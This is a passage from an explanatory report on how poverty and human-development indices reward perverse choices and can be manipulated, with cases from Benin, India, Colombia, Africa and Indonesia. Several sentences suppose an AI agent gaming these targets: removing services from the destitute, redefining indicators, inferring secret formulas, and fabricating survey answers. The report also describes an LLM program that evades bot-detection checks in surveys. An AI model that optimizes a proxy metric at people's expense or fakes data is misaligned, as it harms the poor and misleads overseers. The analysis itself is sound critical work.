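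Ravallion concluded that a poor country's health care could collapse and its HDI still rise with even slight economic growth. The index valued a year of life in Liberia at 1.7 percent of average income, so growth of about 2 percent would have offset the loss of a year. Zimbabwe's figure was so extreme because its income, $176 per person, was barely above the $163 minimum that UNDP then used. With today's minimum of $100, the imaginary poor country in the table would need growth of between 5 and 6 percent to offset the loss of one year, and about 35 percent, or several good years of growth, to offset the loss of five.

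Schooling has the opposite problem. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), Ravallion found that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. In Benin, one more year of average adult schooling counts as much as about $1,170 of income per person, or nearly three and a half years of life expectancy. If Benin gained that year of schooling and lost three years of life expectancy, its HDI would rise from 0.515 to 0.516. An agent told to raise the index would accept that exchange.

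### The dispute over the 2010 formula

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the new formula. He argued that a country that had just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before. The old formula, an ordinary average, could not reflect this because it gave health the same importance however healthy a country was. The new one, a geometric mean, gives health more importance as life expectancy falls. If Benin's life expectancy fell to 50, the implied value of an extra year would rise from $339 to about $460.

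Rodríguez also objected to reading the trade-offs as the value of life. He wrote that the HDI measures capabilities, not social welfare, so the huge gap in prices mostly reflects how little an extra dollar adds to the capabilities of people in rich countries. The table supports this point. A year of life is worth about fifteen times as many dollars in the rich country as in Benin. If the rich country has an education index of 0.9, a dollar adds about twelve times as much to Benin's HDI as to the rich country's, while a year of life adds only about 1.2 times as much to the rich country's HDI as to Benin's.

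Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that trade-offs are ratios of weights. He thought it inconsistent to reject the old formula for its constant trade-offs and then dismiss questions about the new formula's trade-offs. He also pointed out that the weight on longevity had fallen, especially in poor countries. This is true of Benin, where an extra year of life expectancy adds 0.0042 to the index instead of the 0.0051 it would add to an ordinary average. Ravallion agreed that the old formula had needed changing, but preferred the economist Satya Chakravarty's index, which applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then adds the results. Rodríguez objected that this index dropped the special treatment of income without an ethical reason.

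In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Sudhir Anand (2018) argues for returning to the ordinary average. His main reason is a principle he and Sen had called the "universality of life claims": an extra year of life should count the same wherever a person lives and whatever her income or schooling. The geometric mean violates this principle because it multiplies the three dimensions together. Anand cites Chakravarty's calculation that fifty more years of life expectancy would have raised Zimbabwe's 2010 HDI by less than 0.1. With today's goalposts, fifty years would add about 0.26 to an ordinary average. He also repeats Ravallion's finding that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. If the income index is zero, no improvement in health changes the HDI.

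Going back to the old formula would satisfy Anand's principle, which concerns points on the index, but the price of a year of life in dollars would still differ between countries. In the table, the price under the ordinary average is thirteen times as high in the rich country as in Benin. A government choosing between a hospital and a factory would still face a price proportional to its people's income.

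Marc Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replied that an additional year is worth more to the person living it if she is healthy, educated and not poor. Anyone would rather spend an extra year with an Italian's income and schooling than with a Zimbabwean's. Fleurbaey thinks people find this shocking because they confuse how much a year adds to someone's life with how urgent it is to provide it. He would account for urgency in a separate step, using a social welfare function that gives priority to people who are worse off. UNDP publishes the countries' scores but does not take this second step. Saving lives in poor countries would count as less important only if someone tried to maximize the plain sum of all countries' HDIs, which he calls a very unappealing objective.

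That defence works as long as people read the index and then apply their own priorities. But an AI system instructed to raise the world's total HDI would be pursuing the sum that Fleurbaey rejects. His argument also has little bearing on choices within a single country, since a Zimbabwean government that accepted 52 cents for a year of life would not have been comparing its citizens with Italians.

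Fleurbaey accepts that a multiplicative index is very sensitive to where its zero points are set. He proposes that zero should mark a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters, such as an income below subsistence. On that view, setting the minimum income is an ethical judgement with large consequences, because it determines how much the index values a year of life in the poorest countries.

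### Why the MPI favours the least poor

In *A Quick-Fix for Perverse Incentives Inherent in Mainstream Multidimensional Poverty Measures*, a World Bank working paper, Benoit Decerf (2025) shows that policies minimizing the MPI's adjusted headcount ratio prioritize the least intensely poor people over the most intensely poor.

Suppose one person is deprived in nutrition, sanitation, cooking fuel and electricity. Nutrition has a weight of 3/18 and each of the others 1/18, so her deprivation score is 6/18. She counts as poor because this is exactly the cutoff of one third. A second person is deprived in all ten indicators and scores 18/18. Each lives alone, and the government can afford one toilet.

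If the first person gets the toilet, her score falls to 5/18 and she no longer counts as poor. The index excludes the deprivations of people who are not poor, so the sum falls by her full 6/18. If the second person gets the toilet instead, the sum falls by only 1/18. To get the same 6/18 reduction from the second person without improving health or education, the government would have to provide a toilet, electricity, clean cooking fuel, safe water, better housing and household assets.

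The jump at the cutoff causes this. Just above it, a person adds a third of a point to the sum, and just below it she adds nothing. If a government can remove deprivations in steps of 1/18 at equal cost, the return on taking someone out of poverty depends on how poor she is at the start:

| Starting score | Steps needed to leave poverty | Fall in the sum | Fall per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/18 | 1 | 6/18 | 6.0/18 |
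| 7/18 | 2 | 7/18 | 3.5/18 |
| 9/18 | 4 | 9/18 | 2.3/18 |
| 12/18 | 7 | 12/18 | 1.7/18 |
| 18/18 | 13 | 18/18 | 1.4/18 |

The same jump can reward harm. The MPI would fall if a programme took safe water away from five people who lack nearly everything else, which adds 5/18 to the sum, and used the money for one toilet for someone at the cutoff.

Simpler measures have a similar flaw. *Person Equivalent Headcount Measures of Poverty* (2015) notes that headcounts encourage policymakers and charities to concentrate on the least poor, and that policymakers know this well. Unlike a headcount, the MPI gives 1/18 for a toilet whose owner remains poor, but this is small next to the 6/18 for crossing the poverty line.

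A plain list of separate indicators would not have this bias, since each toilet would lower the number of people without one by the same amount. But the list could not show that the second person lacks everything at once. In *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents*, Sabina Alkire (2010) considers showing this overlap the main thing an index adds. She quotes an international commission's finding that being both poor and sick harms people far more than the two problems would separately. Yet the MPI only adds up weights, so two deprivations count the same whether one poor person has both or two poor people have one each.

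The cutoffs within each indicator create a smaller version of the problem. A family that shares a decent toilet with its neighbours and a family with no toilet both count as deprived in sanitation. Moving the first family above the cutoff is probably cheaper, and it improves the index just as much as moving the second. Leeds University Business School's *Measuring poverty so that the poorest are not left behind* compares two parts of Bangladesh, Dhaka and Rajshahi. In 2007 they had very similar rates of sanitation deprivation, but more people in Rajshahi were in the two worst categories.

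In *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data*, Tavares (2026) proposes a remedy that needs only a ranking of the categories. A deprived person's score on an indicator is the share of the population that is better off than they are, divided by the share that is better off than the worst-off person. If 60 percent of people have their own toilet, 25 percent share one and 15 percent have none, someone who shares scores 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 0.71, and someone with no toilet scores 1. Using Brazilian administrative data, Tavares finds that people deprived in only a few indicators can be very badly off in those. The method doesn't change the rule for who counts as poor, so the jump at the cutoff remains.

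### Repairing the MPI

Decerf proposes changing the formula but not the definition of who is poor. The repaired index keeps every property of the adjusted headcount ratio except dimensional breakdown.

Changing only the formula can reduce the incentive. Suppose each poor person contributes only the part of her score above 5/18, the highest score a person can have without being poor. The person at the cutoff then contributes 1/18, and the person deprived in everything contributes 13/18. Giving either of them a toilet lowers the sum by 1/18. Ending undernutrition, which has a weight of 3/18, lowers it by 3/18 for the person deprived in everything and by only 1/18 for the person at the cutoff. However, it is no longer obvious how to divide the total among the indicators, because the nutrition deprivation of the person at the cutoff has a weight of 3/18, which is more than her whole contribution.

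Under the existing MPI the division is easy. For each indicator, take the share of the population that is both poor and deprived in it, and multiply by the indicator's weight. These products add up to the MPI:

MPI = sum over indicators of (weight × share of people who are poor and deprived in that indicator)

Alkire and Foster (2019), in *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement*, describe this property as one of the main reasons governments have adopted the measure. *Intercensal updating using structure-preserving methods and satellite imagery* (2021), which maps poverty in Senegal, notes that the indicators' contributions match the usual responsibilities of ministries. A minister of education can see how much the education indicators contribute to measured poverty, and others can hold her accountable for that contribution.

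Decerf answers that the breakdown doesn't contain the information needed to find the best policy, and can mislead governments about where progress came from. The example with one toilet shows the second problem. Before the government builds the toilet, the two people's scores add up to 24/18, of which health accounts for 9/18. Once the first person has the toilet, she drops out of the sum, so her undernutrition is no longer counted. The total falls by 6/18 and health's part by 3/18. Half of the improvement therefore appears under health and only a sixth under sanitation, although the government built a toilet and she is as undernourished as before.

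Making the index sensitive to inequality among the poor requires giving up the breakdown by indicator. Alkire and Foster prove that no multidimensional poverty measure can have this breakdown and also always rise when a deprivation moves from a less poor person to a poorer one, with both remaining poor. If an index is a sum of separate terms for each indicator, each term depends on how many poor people have that deprivation. Moving the deprivation from one poor person to another leaves that number unchanged, so the index does not change.

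Tavares lists earlier measures by Nicole Rippin, by Gaurav Datt, and by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu that give up the usual breakdown to put extra weight on deprivations that occur together in the same person. *A rank-dependent multidimensional deprivation index* (2023) weights people by their rank, as the Gini index of income inequality does, and it also lacks the usual breakdown. Alkire and Foster's own version raises each poor person's score to a power before averaging. A power of 0 gives the headcount ratio, 1 gives the MPI, and 2 gives the squared count measure.

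Even with squared scores, giving a toilet to the person at the cutoff lowers the sum slightly more than giving one to the person deprived in everything. The first removes (6/18)², or 36/324, while the second lowers that person's contribution from 324/324 to 289/324, a fall of 35/324. For someone who starts at 10/18, the fall is only 19/324. With a power of 3, the toilet counts more than four times as much for the poorest person as for the one at the cutoff, but it still counts less for a person at 8/18 than for the person at 6/18. A measure designed to be sensitive to inequality can therefore leave much of the jump at the cutoff in place.

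Alkire and Foster recommend using the measures together, with the MPI supplying the breakdown and the squared count showing inequality. They also derive an approximate substitute for a breakdown of the squared count, using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a total among its contributors. Using both measures is reasonable for people studying a country's poverty. But if an optimizer has only one target, someone must still decide which measure it should minimize, and Decerf's case against using the ordinary MPI for that purpose is strong. A government can keep publishing the MPI breakdown for its ministries without making the MPI the optimizer's objective.

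### When software looks for the cheapest reduction

Decerf's result concerns what the formula rewards, but a ministry may be unable to act on that incentive even if it wants to. A health ministry usually knows who is undernourished but not which of them also lack electricity or a toilet, so it cannot pick out the people who are one deprivation away from the cutoff. Software with the whole household survey can find them by sorting a table.

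In *Multidimensional Poverty Alleviation*, Hamie, Hlasny and Jouni (2024) describe four models that do something close to this. They built the models while working on a poverty project at a United Nations commission for western Asia, to decide which deprivations a government should remove to reach a given MPI target. They applied them to Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Mauritania and Tunisia, using a regional index with fourteen indicators and a poverty cutoff of 20 percent.

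Their second model has the best information. It uses a table of every household's deprivations to search for the set of changes that reaches the target with the least "effort", which covers money, staff, time and political will. The program selects households near the cutoff without being instructed to, because a unit of effort lowers the total most there. The model also counts effort per household but poverty per person, so the most efficient targets are large families that are barely poor.

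Hamie and colleagues' comparison of the models lists aid that goes to poor households without lifting them out of poverty as "resource waste". The second model avoids this except in rare cases when the target is very ambitious. A toilet for the person deprived in everything would be waste in this sense, although it would still lower the MPI. Their first model instead picks the indicator that contributes most to the MPI and, in one version, starts with the households that have the highest deprivation scores. The preference for people near the cutoff therefore comes from the goal of finding the cheapest reduction, and a programmer can choose a different goal.

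Less detailed data weaken the preference but do not remove it. The third model cannot select individual households, so for each area and indicator it estimates the share of deprived poor people who would leave poverty if that one deprivation ended, and it favours the indicators with the highest share. Hamie and colleagues report that models with imprecise targeting are much less cost-effective. Some of the inefficiency they measure is help for people who would still be poor after receiving it, or who are not deprived enough to be counted as poor.

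The search also narrows what a government does. Hamie and colleagues conclude that targeting fewer living conditions could be a cheaper way to lower the MPI, and they advise middle-income Arab countries to put more resources into education. This may be good advice, but it depends partly on the weights and the cutoff. In the global MPI, an optimizer could move the woman in the toilet example below the cutoff by fixing any one of sanitation, cooking fuel or electricity, since each is worth 1/18. It would pick whichever was cheapest to fix, regardless of which she needed most.

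These programs have safeguards that an AI agent might lack. Hamie and colleagues let deprivations be removed but not added, and they do not let anyone who is not poor become poor. Without the first rule, a program could take water from five destitute people to pay for one toilet. It could also take up to five living-standard items from a person who had no deprivations, since a score of 5/18 counts the same as zero. An agent that can move budgets, close services and redirect supplies has such options unless someone rules them out.

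Even if new deprivations were forbidden, the barely poor would still be helped first. In *Counting and Accounting*, a study of how well public spending reduces multidimensional poverty, Santos, Lustig and Miranda Zanetti define two standards for an ideal budget. One seeks the largest fall in the MPI, and the other starts with the most intensely poor. They also suggest raising the poverty cutoff to focus on the poorest. On its own, a higher cutoff would make the jump larger, because with a cutoff of one half, a person who just crossed it would take 9/18 out of the sum. The poorest-first standard avoids the problem by setting the order in advance, but a government that adopts it must accept a slower fall in the MPI.

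## Changing definitions and data to improve a poverty index

Helping the barely poor first still improves some people's lives, for example by giving them a toilet. A government or an AI system can also lower a poverty index without improving anyone's life, by changing what the index counts or the data used to calculate it. The temptation to do this is strongest when the index is an official target, as it is for several governments.

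### National MPIs as targets

Many countries now publish their own MPI, with indicators that suit local conditions. Colombia launched one in 2011 and set out to cut the share of people in multidimensional poverty from 35 percent to 22 percent by 2014. It met this target and then a second one, 18 percent by 2018. *Multidimensional Poverty Measures as Relevant Policy Tools* (Alkire, 2018) describes the routine behind these results. The president chaired a poverty roundtable of fifteen ministers, who could not send deputies. They reviewed the index's fifteen indicators, and any indicator behind schedule triggered an alert and a policy response. The health minister recalled learning there that he could not reach his own goals without the ministers of water, housing, education and the environment.

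Costa Rica published its index in October 2015 and compared it with the national budget. Some indicators had no money assigned to them. The president then decreed that later budgets must reflect the levels of both monetary and multidimensional poverty.

Alkire, who co-designed the method behind these indices, credits them with coordinating ministries, exposing gaps in spending and showing which regions fall behind. Most of these benefits come from reading the index, and Costa Rica could have found its unfunded indicators without setting any target. The evidence that targets reduce poverty is weaker. Alkire does not compare Colombia's progress with what would have happened without the roundtable, and she notes that there was still little research on how an MPI helps governments coordinate. Nothing in her account suggests that Colombia manipulated its figures, but meeting a target on schedule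 is not enough to establish whether ministries improved people's lives or learned how to move the index. Colombia also set its targets for the share of people in poverty, a measure that rewards concentrating on people near the cutoff even more than the full MPI does.

Both countries also use their national MPI to decide which households qualify for programmes. This is practical because the survey questions fit on a short eligibility form with few changes. But a minister with a target to meet would like a household to appear less deprived, while a household that wants a benefit would like to appear more deprived, so the direction of any error depends on who controls the form.

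### India's choice of indicators

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, publishes a national MPI that adds maternal health and bank accounts to the ten indicators in the global index. The institute reported that about 135 million people left poverty between 2015–16 and 2019–21. *Assumptions Matter* (Krishnan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) recalculated this figure from the same national health surveys, but changed two definitions and the method of counting.

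The change that mattered was to the maternal health indicator. NITI Aayog counts a household as deprived on this indicator if a woman in it gave birth in the past five years and, for her latest birth, had fewer than four antenatal visits or no trained help at the delivery. A household with no birth in those five years cannot count as deprived on it, and 75 percent of households were in this position in 2019–21. Krishnan and colleagues instead counted a household as deprived if any woman of childbearing age in it was anaemic, since studies link anaemia to deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. They tried one version that counts only severe anaemia and another that also counts moderate anaemia.

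By NITI Aayog's method, the share of people in poverty fell from 25 to 15 percent. In the version with moderate anaemia, it fell from 28.3 to 21.6 percent, and 72 million people left poverty, little more than half the official figure. Poverty also rose in Delhi and Punjab in this version, although NITI Aayog reported a fall in every state. The version with only severe anaemia gives almost the same national rates as the official method. Both versions include the new housing definition and the new way of counting, so those changes probably made little difference to the overall rate. Nearly all of the gap comes from moderate anaemia. The share of people living with a woman who had moderate or severe anaemia rose from under 20 percent to over 30 percent between the two surveys.

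Krishnan and colleagues mention reports that the government may have rigged the index. Their recalculation cannot establish this, because they also chose one definition among many, and poverty fell under every definition they tried. There is also a reasonable case for the official indicator, since they accept that antenatal care is associated with fewer deaths of mothers and newborns, and a health ministry can provide it directly. But in capability terms, a clinic visit is an input, while being free of anaemia is a functioning. An index that uses the input can improve while the functioning gets worse, as happened in India.

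Under this definition, measured deprivation in maternal health can also fall because fewer families have babies, even if no clinic improves. Krishnan and colleagues worry that this biases comparisons between regions and social groups with different birth rates. An AI agent minimizing the index could treat a falling birth rate as progress.

Bank accounts raise a different problem, because a family can have an account and never use it. Krishnan and colleagues group accounts with electricity, drinking water, sanitation and cooking fuel, which a government programme can deliver to whole regions, unlike nutrition or household assets. Adding the indicator also changes the weights of the other living-standard indicators. If seven of them share a third of the total weight equally, each is worth 1/21 instead of the global index's 1/18.

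Consider a family that is deprived in all six of the original living-standard indicators and in nothing else:

| Index | Bank account | Deprivation score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six living-standard indicators | Not counted | 6/18 = 0.333 | Yes |
| Seven living-standard indicators | No | 7/21 = 0.333 | Yes |
| Seven living-standard indicators | Yes | 6/21 = 0.286 | No |

Opening an account takes this family out of measured poverty, although it still has no electricity, safe water or decent toilet. With these weights, a household that has an account but lacks anything else on the living-standard list scores lower than it did under the old index. A household without an account scores the same or higher. Measured poverty therefore falls faster when accounts spread quickly between two surveys. Krishnan and colleagues did not recalculate the index without bank accounts, so the size of this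 effect in India is still unknown.

Decisions about missing data can also change the index. NITI Aayog leaves out people for whom it lacks data on any indicator other than maternal health. If poor households are more likely to have missing data, this makes the country look less poor. Krishnan and colleagues count everyone who lives in a poor household, and so find more people deprived in nutrition and assets. An optimizer could exploit NITI Aayog's rule by collecting less data in the poorest places.

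The ranking of states by poverty reduction also depends on how the reduction is calculated. NITI Aayog named Bihar as the state with the largest reduction, which is correct in percentage points, but a very poor state has more points to lose. As a percentage of each state's starting rate, Goa had the largest reduction and Bihar ranked somewhere in the middle.

If an AI system helps write the statistical method, changing the definitions would be its cheapest way to improve the index, because this requires no new clinics or pipes and affects the whole population at once. A system that can only spend a budget does not have this option.

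### Official counts before and after payment

Changing a definition doesn't change people's survey answers, so outsiders with the same data can redo the calculation. False records are harder to deal with because the raw data are wrong. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, looked for false records in Africa by comparing administrative data with household surveys on the same facts. Schools and clinics report the administrative totals to a ministry, while survey interviewers ask families directly.

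In 2000 GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child who received the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, known as DTP3. GAVI relied on the governments' own reports. IHME, a health research institute at the University of Washington, found that countries in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional immunized children, while independent surveys indicated 7.4 million. GAVI had paid $290 million, but the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

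Clinics might overcount for innocent reasons, so Sandefur and Glassman compared DTP3 with measles vaccination, which earned no such payment. Their sample covered 41 African countries before and after 2000. Once the payments began, overstatement of coverage grew for DTP3 but not for measles. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a summary of this work, puts the resulting overestimate of DTP3 coverage at 5 percent.

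Targets for improvement magnify small errors. GAVI paid for increases in coverage, so a 5 percent error in coverage can coexist with IHME's much larger discrepancy. Suppose a country's true coverage rises from 60 to 66 percent, but officials overstate the second figure by 5 percent and report 69.3 percent. The reported gain is then 9.3 points instead of 6, an overstatement of 55 percent.

Other evidence makes it less clear how much of the overstatement is due to payment. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* matched official figures with surveys in 71 cases. Official coverage was higher for all five vaccines, with median differences of 26 to 30 percent, and DTP3 was no worse than the others. This held whether or not a country was eligible for GAVI money. The study looked at levels of coverage, not changes before and after payments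 began, so it doesn't contradict Sandefur and Glassman's finding, but it does suggest that most of the overstatement has other causes. A Center for Global Development commentary on the earlier GAVI analysis said that well-meaning officials with few resources might have overestimated coverage, and that the surveys might also contain large errors.

A similar pattern appeared in primary schools after many African countries abolished school fees and replaced them with government grants for each pupil, so that a school that reported more pupils received more money. The Center for Global Development reports that official and survey enrolment differed by 2.4 percentage points before fees ended and that the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. Sandefur and Glassman conclude that the schools misled their own governments, whereas in the vaccine case governments misled a donor. A minister might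 therefore pursue a schooling target in good faith and never learn that some of the reported progress was false.

The overall pattern hides a lot of variation between countries, as figures from Sandefur and Glassman's presentation of the work show:

| Country and period | Fees abolished | Official enrolment (%) | Survey enrolment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | 2003 | 56.4 to 74.2 | 82.3 to 78.7 |
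| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | 2003 | 81.9 to 98.7 | 85.4 to 87.3 |
| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | 2001 | 49.3 to 86.2 | 35.0 to 73.1 |
| Lesotho, 2004–2009 | 2000 | 73.9 to 71.9 | 80.9 to 88.8 |

In Kenya and Rwanda, official enrolment rose by about 17 points or more while the surveys showed little change or a small decline. But Kenya's official figure started far below the survey figure, so part of its rise could reflect better recording of children who were already in school. Tanzania's official figures were about 13 points too high at the end of the period, but they were about as inflated at the start, so the two sources agree on the growth. In Lesotho, the official figures did not show an improvement that appeared in the surveys. The estimate of 10 points comes from only 21 such changes in 14 countries.

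Some of the difference between official records and surveys also has legitimate causes. The Center for Global Development's working group on African data points out that a register can list a child who rarely attends, and that some private schools report nothing to the ministry. Outside Africa, official records in fifteen countries showed slightly lower enrolment than surveys did.

National MPIs usually rely on household surveys, which protects them from inflated registers. The HDI is more exposed because expected years of schooling depend on enrolment rates, which often come from ministries. If Benin's enrolment were overstated by 10 percent at every age, its expected years of schooling would rise from 10.4 to 11.4 and its HDI from 0.515 to 0.527. That HDI gain equals more than two years of global progress at the pre-2020 pace.

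Revisions to income statistics can move an index in the same way. According to the Center for Global Development, Nigeria updated the base year for its national accounts after twenty years, which raised the estimated size of its economy by 89 percent. For a country with Benin's figures, a revision of that size to income per person would raise the HDI from 0.515 to 0.544. The new Nigerian accounts may well have been more accurate, so a jump without any change in people's lives does not prove manipulation. In Cameroon, official prices rose by 3.1 percent a year between 1996 and 2001, while prices from household surveys rose by 4.6 percent. Measured poverty fell by 14 percentage points using the official prices and by just under 10 using the survey prices. The working group could not tell whether the discrepancy came from a mistake, a difference in method or politics.

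### Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

Before it had an MPI, Colombia used a poverty score called Sisbén to decide who qualified for social programmes. Sisbén combined answers about housing, utilities, education and household make-up into a score from 0, for the poorest families, to 100. Urban families with 47 points or fewer could get subsidized health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

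Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied records for about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. At first many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials. From 1998, far more families scored at or just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it. This gap grew in later years.

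Camacho and Conover ruled out several innocent explanations. The formula itself does not produce unusually many scores below 47. Applying it to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had no benefit at stake, shows no jump. Municipalities did not turn to poorer neighbourhoods when the jump appeared.

In most places the recorded score matched the formula's result for the recorded answers, so officials had mainly changed the answers, not the scores. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 percent fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods, but their records all listed the same schooling,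 earnings and possessions, and the same score of 31.

The motive seems to have been electoral. The jump at the cutoff was larger where mayoral races were close, but only in the six months before a vote. It was somewhat smaller where there were more community organizations or newspaper readers, although Camacho and Conover call this evidence only suggestive. They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores lowered, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

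The fraud may have given health insurance to people in real need whom the formula had missed, or it may have let people with political connections take places from poorer families. Either way, the scores had become a poor guide to need. The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its new formula secret.

Secrecy is normal for proxy-means tests, and there is evidence from Indonesia on how people behave under it. Critics had feared that families would avoid buying useful things if they could lose benefits for owning them, much as the window taxes of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain famously led people to board up their windows. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports a nationwide experiment that tested whether families responded in a similar way.

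In 2015 Indonesia conducted a census of 25 million households to choose recipients for its programmes. Banerjee and colleagues arranged for the questions to differ at random between the country's 34 provinces. Households in some provinces had to say whether they owned a flat-screen television, and those in others how many rooms they had. Questions about active SIM cards and modern toilets were split between provinces in the same way. Households knew that the census would help decide who got benefits but did not know the formula, which used none of these questions.

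About six months later, a separate national survey asked everyone about all four items. Households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. Retailers' sales data showed no matching fall, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96 percent of the drop was misreporting. A year later the difference had disappeared. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect, and the number of active SIM cards did not change.

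Families did not give up televisions in order to look poor, at least when the formula was secret and televisions were one question among many. But the question on the eligibility form led people to hide their televisions in a different survey for a while. Although that survey played no part in choosing recipients, the government uses it to calculate poverty rates.

The contrast with Colombia probably arose because Colombian officials knew the formula and handled the answers, while an Indonesian household knew only the questions and could misreport only its own possessions. A secret formula therefore gives an eligibility test some protection, but a national MPI can't be secret without losing the public scrutiny that let Krishnan and colleagues recalculate India's. Alkire considers it an advantage that many countries publish their data and computer code. A government that uses its public MPI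 to select recipients gives up the protection that Indonesia had. Secrecy would not stop an AI agent with access to the records for long, since the agent could infer much of a formula by comparing past answers with past decisions.

### Machine-written answers and satellite estimates

Language models have made convincing false survey answers easy to produce. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program Westwood built to complete online questionnaires as an invented person with a particular age, education, income and home state. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard tests for inattentive or automated respondents. Its answers were also consistent with one another. For example, reported rent rose with income, and invented people over 65 had children but spent no time at children's sports events. Westwood showed that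 the program could skew a poll if instructed to. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, and much stronger models have since been released.

This experiment showed that a model can complete a survey convincingly, but not that many have done so in practice. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a program would also have to get past survey companies' tracking of respondents' identities, devices and behaviour over many surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply, and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants.

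Prolific also paid for the main attempt so far to measure the problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not human. It flagged about 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots. In an earlier trial, Prolific's detection tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot test the tool and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result. The study's lead author, a Prolific employee, agrees that the situation could change quickly.

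The surveys behind most MPIs are less exposed to fake respondents, because interviewers visit people at home. Online wellbeing questionnaires are easier to contaminate, and a company that trained an AI system on their results could reward it for satisfying people who do not exist. For household surveys, the more plausible risk is that officials or interviewers invent interviews. Camacho and Conover could spot the 45,000 people with a score of 31 because their answers were the same. A language model could have written different answers for 45,000 households, each with plausible ages, jobs and possessions. Nobody has documented this in a poverty survey, but Westwood demonstrated the abilities it requires.

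Satellite images could reduce reliance on answers that may be false. Researchers have used them to map poverty in Senegal between censuses, and Sherman and colleagues (2026) use them to estimate the HDI. But the images cannot show how long people live or how many years they spent at school, so the HDI estimates depend on visible features that tend to accompany a high HDI in places where statisticians already know it.

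That relationship holds as long as nobody builds things to change the estimate. If a province's funding depended on its satellite score, its government could pave roads and replace thatched roofs with metal ones, and the score might rise even if no child stayed in school longer. This would be the causal form of Goodhart's law. The roads and roofs would still benefit the people who used them. No government is known to have done this, and the likely size of the effect is unknown. An AI agent with a construction budget would be able to optimize such a score more easily than a ministry, because it could test many building plans against a copy of the model before construction began.

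## Education and health scores without ability or choice

Even when records are accurate, an indicator can rise while people still lack the ability or choice it stands for. A child can attend school for every year on the register and still not learn to read, and a woman can give birth in a clinic that cannot stop a haemorrhage. A family can own a latrine because an official threatened to cancel its food ration.

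### Years of schooling and learning

The HDI measures education in years. Expected years of schooling is the number of years a child starting school now would spend in school if today's enrolment rates at each age stayed the same. Statisticians calculate it by adding up those rates. Suppose 90 percent of children attend school at each of the six ages from 6 to 11, 60 percent at each of the four from 12 to 15, and 20 percent at each of the three from 16 to 18. The total is 5.4 + 2.4 + 0.6, or 8.4 years. This total doesn't measure what children learn, and pupils who fail and repeat a year can even raise it, because they stay enrolled for longer.

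*An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert, 2024) objects to UNDP's use of the ordinary average to combine children's expected years of schooling with adults' actual years. UNDP's reason is that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school. In the 2020 data, Burkina Faso had 9.27 expected years and only 1.64 years among adults, the highest ratio of any country. A geometric mean would have lowered its education index from 0.312 to 0.237 and its HDI from 0.452 to about 0.41.

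Urzúa and Vilbert also believe that some countries persistently overstate expected schooling. They compare each country's figure with the average schooling of its adults two decades later. In Afghanistan, for example, expected schooling was 5.9 years in 2000, but adults averaged 3.9 years in 2019. This is weak evidence of exaggeration because the later average covers everyone aged 25 and over, including people who were already past school age in 2000. Urzúa and Vilbert also acknowledge that expected schooling is not strictly a forecast of that average.

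Even a perfect forecast of years would not reveal what children learn in them. The World Bank therefore calculates learning-adjusted years, using a scale on which a test score of 625 represents advanced attainment:

learning-adjusted years = expected years of school × (average test score ÷ 625)

In the World Bank's 2020 figures for Sierra Leone, a child could expect 9.6 years of school by the age of 18, and the average test score was 316. Adjusting for learning cuts the 9.6 years to 4.9, or about half. The government began abolishing school fees in 2018. Enrolment then surged, but learning did not readily follow, according to *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and Fab AI's report on a trial in the country's schools. One more year of school of the same quality would add 0.5 to the adjusted figure, about as much as raising the average test score by a tenth. An index that counts only years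 would rise with the extra year but not with better teaching.

The World Bank's *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026) includes both years of schooling and test scores. Low-income countries average 52 of the 188 points available for education and high-income countries average 152, with learning accounting for most of the variation. The Bank also reports that over the past fifteen years nearly two-thirds of low- and middle-income countries declined in nutrition, learning or workforce skills, although incomes rose and poverty fell. But the index weights each component by its effect on future earnings, so it measures productivity more than capability. Being able to read a ballot paper or a medicine label matters to people even if it never raises their wages.

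### A chatbot in Turkish classrooms

Schools can see whether pupils are learning without waiting for international tests, because they mark homework and practice problems every week. Those marks are good evidence of skill as long as the pupils do the work themselves.

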